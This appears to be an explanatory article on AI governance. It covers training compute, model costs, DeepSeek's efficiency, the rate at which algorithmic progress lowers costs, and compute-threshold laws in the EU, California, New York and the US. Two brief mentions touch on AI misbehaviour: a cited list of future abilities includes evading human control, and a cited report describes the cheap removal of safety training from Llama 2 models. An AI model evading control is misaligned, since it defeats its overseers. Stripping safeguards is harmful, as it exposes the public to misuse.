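# Limiting the Spread of the Ability to Train Powerful AI Models

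## What it takes to train a powerful AI model

Limiting the spread of the ability to train powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models is an aim within AI governance, which covers the laws, policies and company practices that steer how people develop and use AI. Its supporters worry about what a sufficiently capable model could do in careless or hostile hands. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) lists three abilities that future models could have: exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, designing biological weapons and evading human control. A government can more easily supervise a handful of companies that spend billions on computing than thousands of small developers, many of them abroad. The measures under discussion include restricting the sale of advanced chips, keeping training methods secret and limiting the publication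 of finished models. These measures affect different parts of model development.

### The stages of training

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights or parameters. Training means finding good values for these numbers. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technology company Meta divides training into two stages.

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training software compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Meta repeated this over 15.6 trillion tokens for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. About half of the tokens were general knowledge, a quarter were mathematics and reasoning, and the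 rest were computer code and text in many languages. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but does not behave like an assistant, and it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

In post-training, developers first fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples of good answers to instructions. They may then show it pairs of answers and adjust the weights to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the software strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Meta largely avoided reinforcement learning in 2024 because it found such methods less stable and harder to scale. Two years later, reinforcement learning was central to the Chinese company DeepSeek's work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and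 coding, applied reinforcement learning to each, and then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists had learned.

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has published an unusually complete timetable for training a smaller model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100s, with about 47 days for pre-training and about nine for post-training. (The H100 is a data-centre chip, of the type called a GPU, made by the American company Nvidia. Analysts often use it as a unit of computing capacity.) At a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million, excluding salaries and the team's earlier experiments on smaller models to work out its recipe.

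### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

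For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, N is 405 billion and D is 15.6 trillion, so

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is the figure Meta itself gives. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and got about 400 trillion operations per second out of each, some two-fifths of what the chip can do on paper. Together the chips performed about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and at that speed the run takes 67 days. The real run used more chip time than this. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that its compilers have since updated, lists 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 78 days on the full cluster. Breakdowns probably explain part of the gap, since Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and another 72 from faults in their memory. At two dollars per chip-hour the bill would come to about $62 million.

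The rule also holds for older models. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Six times their product is 3.15 × 10²³, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. Many newer models are mixture-of-experts models, in which only a fraction of the parameters process any one token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, as in the worked table in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

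The developers of the newest American models publish neither N nor D, so outsiders have to estimate. Our World in Data, using a database from the research group Epoch AI, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026 highest in training compute, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models. An OpenAI research vice-president has disclosed that pre-training used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, according to Lü (2026), *After Training on More Than 100,000 GPUs, OpenAI's New Model Still Faces Safety Challenges*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

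| Model | Year | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
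| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | not public | not public | 9.4 × 10²⁶ (estimate) |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a quarter of the pre-training compute of Meta's 2024 model. Yet DeepSeek places it only three to six months behind the frontier (the highest level of ability reached so far), based on reasoning tests against the American models of early 2026. The comparison makes DeepSeek look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the formula, as applied here, counts only pre-training. It leaves out failed runs, experiments, and the reinforcement learning on all those specialist models.

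### Chips, data and know-how

A developer needs chips, data, know-how and the money to pay for them. Chips are the easiest for a government to control, because they are physical objects whose production depends on very few companies. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's advanced chips, and that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Large data centres also tend to show up on satellite images.

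A lack of data stops fewer people from training a powerful model. Most of the text comes from the open web. Cleaning it takes skill, but some developers give away the result. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, released nine trillion tokens of cleaned pre-training text, along with their code and intermediate versions of the model. But leading companies rarely share the data they commission or generate for post-training.

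Know-how covers the methods, code, data recipes and practical skill that turn chips into a capable model. Its importance is hard to measure, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to do so using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The paper estimates each model's training compute with the 6ND rule, then estimates how much of the difference in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from compute, the release date (a stand-in for methods that everyone shares) and the developer. Ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance.

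Below the frontier, some developers got as much out of their chips as small, less practised ones would get from sixty times the compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell 50-fold over the period. Know-how therefore seems to matter less for taking the lead than for following with less compute, which is what worries anyone trying to limit the spread of training ability. But the fixed score was low enough for a model to pass it in January 2023, and a fall in the compute needed for weak models may not carry over to dangerous ones. The study also counts using stronger models as teachers as part of "secret sauce", so some of what looks like a developer's own skill may come from someone else's model.

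### What the leaders spend

Developers need money to buy the other inputs, and spending at the frontier is growing very fast. Josh You of Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling annually, according to You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Both companies rent nearly all of their chips from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front to build.

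Only part of this money goes into training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training and the other half for serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments used more compute in 2024 than its final training runs did. A follower can avoid much of that expense by learning which experiments succeeded, because it does not have to repeat the ones that failed.

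The accounts of two Chinese developers give an idea of what it costs to follow the leading AI companies. Epoch AI finds that Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for research and development in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax $142 million in the first nine months. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion that year, according to press reports that Epoch AI treats with some caution. At an annual rate, Z.ai was spending about a tenth as much as Anthropic, and MiniMax about a twentieth. An organisation content with a model like Olmo 3 could do the final training run for less than $3 million. The cost of staying in the lead has risen roughly ninetyfold since 2023, if Anthropic's computing bill is a fair guide, though it has been getting cheaper to reach any given level of ability.

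### Training and inference

Inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it, takes far less equipment than training. Producing each token takes about two operations per active parameter, and the model only has to produce the tokens in the answer.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek models in the table, shows the difference. The engineering report *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running it on one server with four older accelerators from the American company AMD. The server produced about 89 tokens per second for a single user, faster than anyone reads, and about 1,330 per second in total when it handled 64 requests at once. Pre-training the model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take a server with eight H100s about 25 years at the speed Meta achieved.

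Inference is expensive for a company that serves the public, such as OpenAI, which has around a billion users. A small group that wants a model for its own purposes doesn't have that expense. Controls that make it hard to assemble thousands of chips may therefore stop the group from training a model but not from running one.

### Three ways to come to hold a model

An actor who wants a powerful model of its own can train one, which takes all the inputs described above.

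A developer can also copy from a stronger model through distillation, which means sending it a large number of questions, collecting the answers and training its own model on them. The developer still needs a model to start from and chips to train it on, but the answers give it some of what the stronger model's makers paid to discover.

Another way to get a powerful model is to obtain the weights of an existing one. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further without repeating any of the original work. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. GPT-6 Astra is hosted this way. Its users don't have the weights, and OpenAI can watch for misuse, refuse requests or close an account. The Llama, Olmo and DeepSeek models are open-weight models, which anyone may download. Pilz and colleagues point out that such a release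 is irreversible, and they count industrial espionage as another way that abilities spread.

Having a model's weights also makes it possible to modify the model cheaply. BlueDot cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat models for less than $200. Fine-tuning for new skills can cost more, but someone else has already paid for the most expensive stage of training. The Olmo team used 224 GPUs for 21 days to continue its best reinforcement-learning run, which comes to about $226,000 at the team's own price per chip-hour.

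### Why the number of capable developers matters

A rule that applies to a few named companies, or to every company above a certain size, covers nearly all dangerous models as long as nobody else can make them. Pilz and colleagues defend such rules because the largest investors will usually discover a new ability first, but they claim only that overseeing these companies addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". An ability that once required the world's largest computing cluster comes within reach of a mid-sized company some years later, and eventually of much smaller groups. It is still just as dangerous, but by then the leading companies have moved on to stronger models and regulators have probably turned their attention to those models.

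How much this matters depends largely on what happens between the time the first model has a given ability and the time many others can have it. Defenders might use that interval to protect themselves. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leading model could find software flaws and help repair them before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where an attacker may keep the advantage even against someone with a better model. In such a field, a longer interval gives defenders more time but doesn't solve the problem, so a government that wants to prevent harm would have to restrict the spread of the ability itself. It would then need to know how quickly the cost of training falls and which of the three routes to a model its restrictions would close.

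## The falling cost of a given capability, up to DeepSeek-V3

Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite this drop along with an example from language models. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match the model for a tenth of the price. Mosaic sold training services, so its claim deserves some caution.

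*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) breaks a similar fall in cost into its parts. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, cost roughly $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019. The researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Computing had become about ten times cheaper per operation, and Karpathy needed about a third as many operations, largely because he used better data and made fewer passes over it. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of a little over two to software that kept the chips busier. That factor is uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how many passes the original run made.

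### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe the fall in cost with two functions. The first, f_h, converts an investment of i dollars into a number of operations b. It improves as hardware gets cheaper. The second, f_a, converts those operations into a model with performance p, and it improves as training methods get better:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

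When either function improves, a developer can reach the same performance for less money. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more developers can then afford that performance. A developer who spends as much as before gets a better model, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a large company can spend $1 billion on a training run, a mid-sized company $10 million and a small group $100,000. Training a model with some ability, X, costs $1 billion at the start, so only the large company can do it. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, in line with the doubling every two years that Pilz and colleagues cite for machine-learning GPUs, and methods improve by a factor of three a year, the cost of X falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The mid-sized company can train the model after 3.2 years, when the cost reaches $10 million, and the small group can after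 6.4 years, when it reaches $100,000. But by the time the mid-sized company has X, the large company's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start.

The large company therefore stays ahead as long as better performance is valuable. For some tasks, further improvement eventually adds little value, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing from improving them further. Followers catch up as the leader nears such a ceiling.

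The example also makes simplifications that Pilz and colleagues later relax. It keeps everyone's budget constant, whereas OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on GPT-3 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. If only the leaders increase their spending, each new ability takes longer to reach everyone else. Secrecy also delays the spread. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing about those of GPT-4 four years later, so others had to rediscover its methods or hire people who knew them.

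Smaller developers may reach some dangerous abilities before the largest investors do. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A specialised biological model could be dangerous and still be cheap enough for many laboratories to train today.

### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

The best-known claim about cheap training came in December 2024, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that scored about as well as the leading American models of the time on many tests. DeepSeek (2024), in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, put the cost of training at $5.576 million. The company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for China because of American export controls. The cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by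 an assumed rental price of two dollars:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The largest entry, 2.664 million chip-hours, is the 180,000 chip-hours DeepSeek needed per trillion tokens multiplied by the 14.8 trillion tokens it used. That is about 54 days on the whole cluster.

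DeepSeek says the total excludes its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. The calculation also omits salaries, and it assumes chips are rented at two dollars an hour, whereas a company that buys them must spend far more upfront. Post-training appears to cost almost nothing partly because DeepSeek taught V3 to reason using the outputs of another of its models, from the DeepSeek-R1 series, and the table doesn't include the cost of developing that model.

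The missing research costs could well be larger than the bill for the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final runs. Some of the research behind V3 also took place elsewhere. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

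In *DeepSeek v3*, the programmer Simon Willison concluded from DeepSeek's figure that a model of the 2024 frontier class could now be trained for less than $6 million. That is true of the final run, but a newcomer with $6 million and no experience could not have produced the model. The figure is closer to what DeepSeek would pay to repeat the run, or what a skilled team with equally good data would pay to follow the published recipe without mistakes. DeepSeek's report describes the model's design in great detail but the data only in general terms.

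### Where DeepSeek saved compute

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B five months before DeepSeek-V3 came out. By the 6ND rule, training DeepSeek-V3 took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one-eleventh of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for Meta's model. DeepSeek-V3 also took about one-eleventh as many chip-hours, 2.8 million compared with 30.8 million.

Nearly all of this difference comes from DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. Most of DeepSeek-V3's layers contain 257 small sub-networks, called experts. One processes every token. The software scores how well the token matches each of the other 256, sends it to the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs.

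This kind of sorting tends to overload a few experts while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier developers discouraged this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones after each training step. It uses the adjusted scores only to decide where tokens go.

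DeepSeek's second technique was to do most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, in a format called FP8, instead of the 16-bit numbers developers commonly used. This saves memory and in theory doubles the speed of those calculations. But 8 bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can reduce the precision of all the numbers that share its scale. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, added up intermediate results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in the older formats. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

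The third technique, a scheduling method called DualPipe, reduces a delay that the mixture-of-experts design creates. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to move between servers, which took about as long as the computation itself. With DualPipe, the chips work on one portion of the data while the network carries another. DeepSeek also limited each token to four servers and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip for handling traffic.

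It is tempting to credit all three techniques with a share of the elevenfold saving, but the chip-hours suggest otherwise. If one divides the operations in each pre-training run by the chip time, both companies averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip. FP8 and DualPipe therefore did not make DeepSeek's chips more productive than Meta's. They probably kept them from being much less productive, given a design that needs a lot of communication and chips with slow connections. (DeepSeek-V3 also has a compressed form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another, but that mainly saves memory when the model is running.)

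Despite the saving, V3 was no weaker than Llama. In DeepSeek's own tests of the two models before post-training, V3 scored 64.4 to Llama's 52.8 on MMLU-Pro and 61.6 to 49.0 on a set of mathematics problems. Llama scored higher on some reading comprehension tests.

Much of the elevenfold fall between July and December reflects the two developers' different choices rather than progress over time. Meta chose a simple dense design when mixture-of-experts models already existed. The fall therefore should not be extrapolated to a yearly rate, which would be more than 300-fold. Attempts to measure the general trend also have difficulty separating developers' choices from progress over time.

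### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given ability, whether from better methods or better data. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train now will take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

That rate, the most widely quoted, comes from researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted equations relating performance to compute and date. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, equivalent to a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8 a year. The data cover only pre-training, and the equations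 assume that all developers at a given date have equally good methods. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could distort the result in either direction. In a later survey of the evidence, Epoch AI accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also estimate a factor of about three a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists their figure alongside that of Ho and colleagues and a guess of four times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The figures are similar partly by coincidence, because *The Price of Progress* is about inference. It found that the price of running finished models on tests fell by a factor of five to ten a year for a given score. To isolate technical progress, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at open-weight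 models, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about three. This result bears on how soon a small group can afford to use a capable model, and isn't a second measurement of how fast training gets cheaper.

A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, measures how quickly the compute needed to reach several levels on an index of AI ability fell between 2023 and 2025. For each level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The average rate, weighted by how reliable Scher judged each line to be, is a fall of about 60 times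 a year, and the median is 16. Scher expected a fall of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval from two to 200.

Scher measures something close to the access effect, since the estimate tracks how little compute anyone needs for an ability once somebody has shown it is possible. The estimate includes gains from post-training and from training on the outputs of stronger models, both of which a real follower can use. But several things push it upwards. Newer developers may tune their models to the tests in the index. Reasoning models also do better partly because they use more compute when they answer, which does not count as training. And with only a handful of models on each line, one odd data point can change a slope greatly. Epoch AI notes that this method has occasionally produced absurd rates, as high as 30,000 times a year.

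Gundlach's estimate of 1.6 times a year comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as possible on eight H100s. A run finishes when the model's prediction error on a fixed body of text falls to a set level. Every record comes with its code, so the evidence is unusually clean. Almost all of the gains in speed come from using fewer operations, and better use of the chips adds only about 10% over the life of the contest. The estimate is low partly because the rules exclude better data, larger models and post-training. When Gundlach makes a rough allowance for better data, the rate rises to about 2.2 times a year.

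Epoch AI's survey found estimates with error bars ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is about ten times a year, with an 80% interval of two to 50. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found is equivalent to about five times a year, but only for a modest level of capability.

### Gains that depend on scale

DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2. If the compute needed for a given result fell tenfold each year, a developer in 2024 would have needed about a millionth of the compute required when GPT-2 was released. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that new methods alone achieved this, because the two models are not so different in design. One possible explanation is that some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

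Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first took a small modern model and removed its improvements one at a time. Most individually saved less than half of the compute. All of them together, including the change of basic design described below, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

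They then trained models of different sizes with two basic designs. The older one, the LSTM, was a standard choice for language before 2017. The newer one, the transformer, underlies nearly all current language models. For both designs, the part of the prediction error that training can remove falls as a power of compute. If it is a × C^(−α) for the old design and b × C^(−β) for the new one, the factor by which the new design reduces the compute needed is

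f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where C is the compute that the old design needs and k is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its advantage grows. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the saving was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and already 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the change of design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens cuts it by another factor of 3.7. They estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 times a year, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in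 hardware.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI objects that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Some economists accept the result more readily. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as established that progress has mostly favoured large training runs, and also considers an extreme case in which better methods bring no benefit until a developer has enough compute to exploit them.

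If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small developers have gained much less from new methods than the usual figures imply. The finding also makes past rates a poor guide to the future. Even if nobody invents anything, a developer who trains ever larger transformers will appear to progress by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with other transformers. Followers already have the transformer, so an ability at today's frontier will become cheaper to train only if somebody finds new methods or better data.

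### Gains from data

Better data is the other explanation for the large estimates. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that it accounts for most of the gains. Early developers trained on raw web pages, while current ones filter the text heavily and add text that other models wrote for a particular purpose. Millidge also sees signs that new methods have begun to matter more, including changes to model design such as DeepSeek's.

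In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, compared the effects of newer data and newer model recipes in an experiment described in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

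The models were tiny by current standards and the tests fairly easy. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection helps small models most, because a large one can absorb nearly everything and needs quantity. They add that much of the work on model design was meant to make very large training runs possible at all. Gundlach is also sceptical, because GPT-2's developers went over a small collection of text many times, and using more text once would have saved them a lot of compute. Gundlach thinks better text itself accounted for a factor of two to four over the period, and the rest came from learning how to use it.

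How much data helps spread training ability depends on whether the data is public. The text collections in Patel and Han's experiment are public, so any developer can download the newest one and benefit immediately. Leading companies also spend billions of dollars on their own data, according to Epoch AI, and a follower has to pay for similar data or extract it from the leaders' models.

### How soon a second-rank developer catches up

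If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, a developer with R times less compute than the leader can match the leader's present model after

t = log R / log g

years. The table applies this to the estimates for training. It assumes that the follower's compute stays constant and that the follower can use every improvement immediately.

| Estimate | Rate per year | Wait with 10 times less compute | Wait with 100 times less compute |
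|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han (small models, public data and recipes) | 1.57 | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| Gundlach (fixed data and size) | 1.6 | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues (extrapolated to 2023 scale) | 2.1 | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues (pre-training) | 2.8 | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |
| Epoch AI (best guess, with post-training) | 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI (median) | 16 | 10 months | 20 months |
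| MIRI (weighted average) | 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

The table omits the estimate in *The Price of Progress* because it concerns running models. The estimate implies that after about two years, running a model of the same ability takes only a tenth as much computation.

Cheaper hardware shortens all of these waits for a developer with a fixed budget in dollars. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the wait with a tenth of the money falls from 2.2 years to about 1.7. Secrecy lengthens the waits, as does the time needed to work out what the leader did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a follower who learned every detail on the day of a release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. A small academic team took about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 from limited public information.

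Some followers have nevertheless caught up faster than most of the table's figures would allow. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, took about ten times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1, which matched it on some tests within months. This guess is speculative, and the two companies may have differed in efficiency from the start, as Meta and DeepSeek did. Epoch AI still doubts that followers can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage at the frontier. Leaders can copy published ideas too, they can afford more experiments, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Followers' main advantage is that they can train on the outputs of the leaders' models, which Epoch AI thinks narrows the gap several-fold but probably doesn't close it.

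A wait of about a year seems the most reasonable guess for a well-funded company with a tenth of the leader's compute and access to the leader's models. The low estimates of how fast costs fall leave out too much of what such a company can use, and the highest one probably reflects some tuning to tests. A developer without access to the leaders' outputs and unpublished methods would have to rely on public data and its own research, so a twofold or threefold fall in cost each year looks more realistic for it. Secrecy and limits on copying might therefore delay a developer of this size by a year or two. A small group with a thousandth of the leader's compute would wait about three years even if costs fell tenfold each year, and longer if the gains depend on scale.

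These waits apply only to developers who have to train the model themselves. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 along with its report, so anyone who wanted a model of that ability could download it.

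## Laws that select developers by training compute

Several governments have written rules that apply only to the most capable models. Most identify these models with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A developer can use the 6ND rule to estimate training compute before a run begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. However, the threshold stays the same until someone changes it, even though the compute needed for any given ability falls every year.

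### Four sets of rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, has the lowest threshold for general-purpose models. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists this threshold as still in force in September. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is safe despite its size. If the Commission rejects this argument, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

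The Act is more lenient towards open-source models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that publishes its weights under a free licence does not have to give regulators, or companies building on its models, the technical documentation that other developers must provide. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Above the threshold, the developer of an open-weight model has the same duties as any other developer. Some of these will be harder to carry out, because the developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

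California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. The law's text, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish basic facts about each such model when they release it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

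Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments of those risks, including the risks from models they use only internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spends on computing every 15 minutes.

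New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now closely resembles the Californian law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The attorney general can now seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The remaining differences include New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, its exemption for academic research and its charges on large developers to pay for oversight, according to MultiState's *New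 York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

A federal law may yet override both state laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill, released in June, that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set the first compute threshold of this kind. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, who held the resulting weights, how the weights were protected and how the models did in safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was lower, at 10²³ operations, which is still a thousand times what AlphaFold took. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and capacity. Such a cluster would have about 100,000 H100s and could perform 10²⁶ operations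 in 29 days at two-fifths of its theoretical speed, the fraction Meta achieved. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Takes effect January 2027 | Revoked January 2025 |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models |
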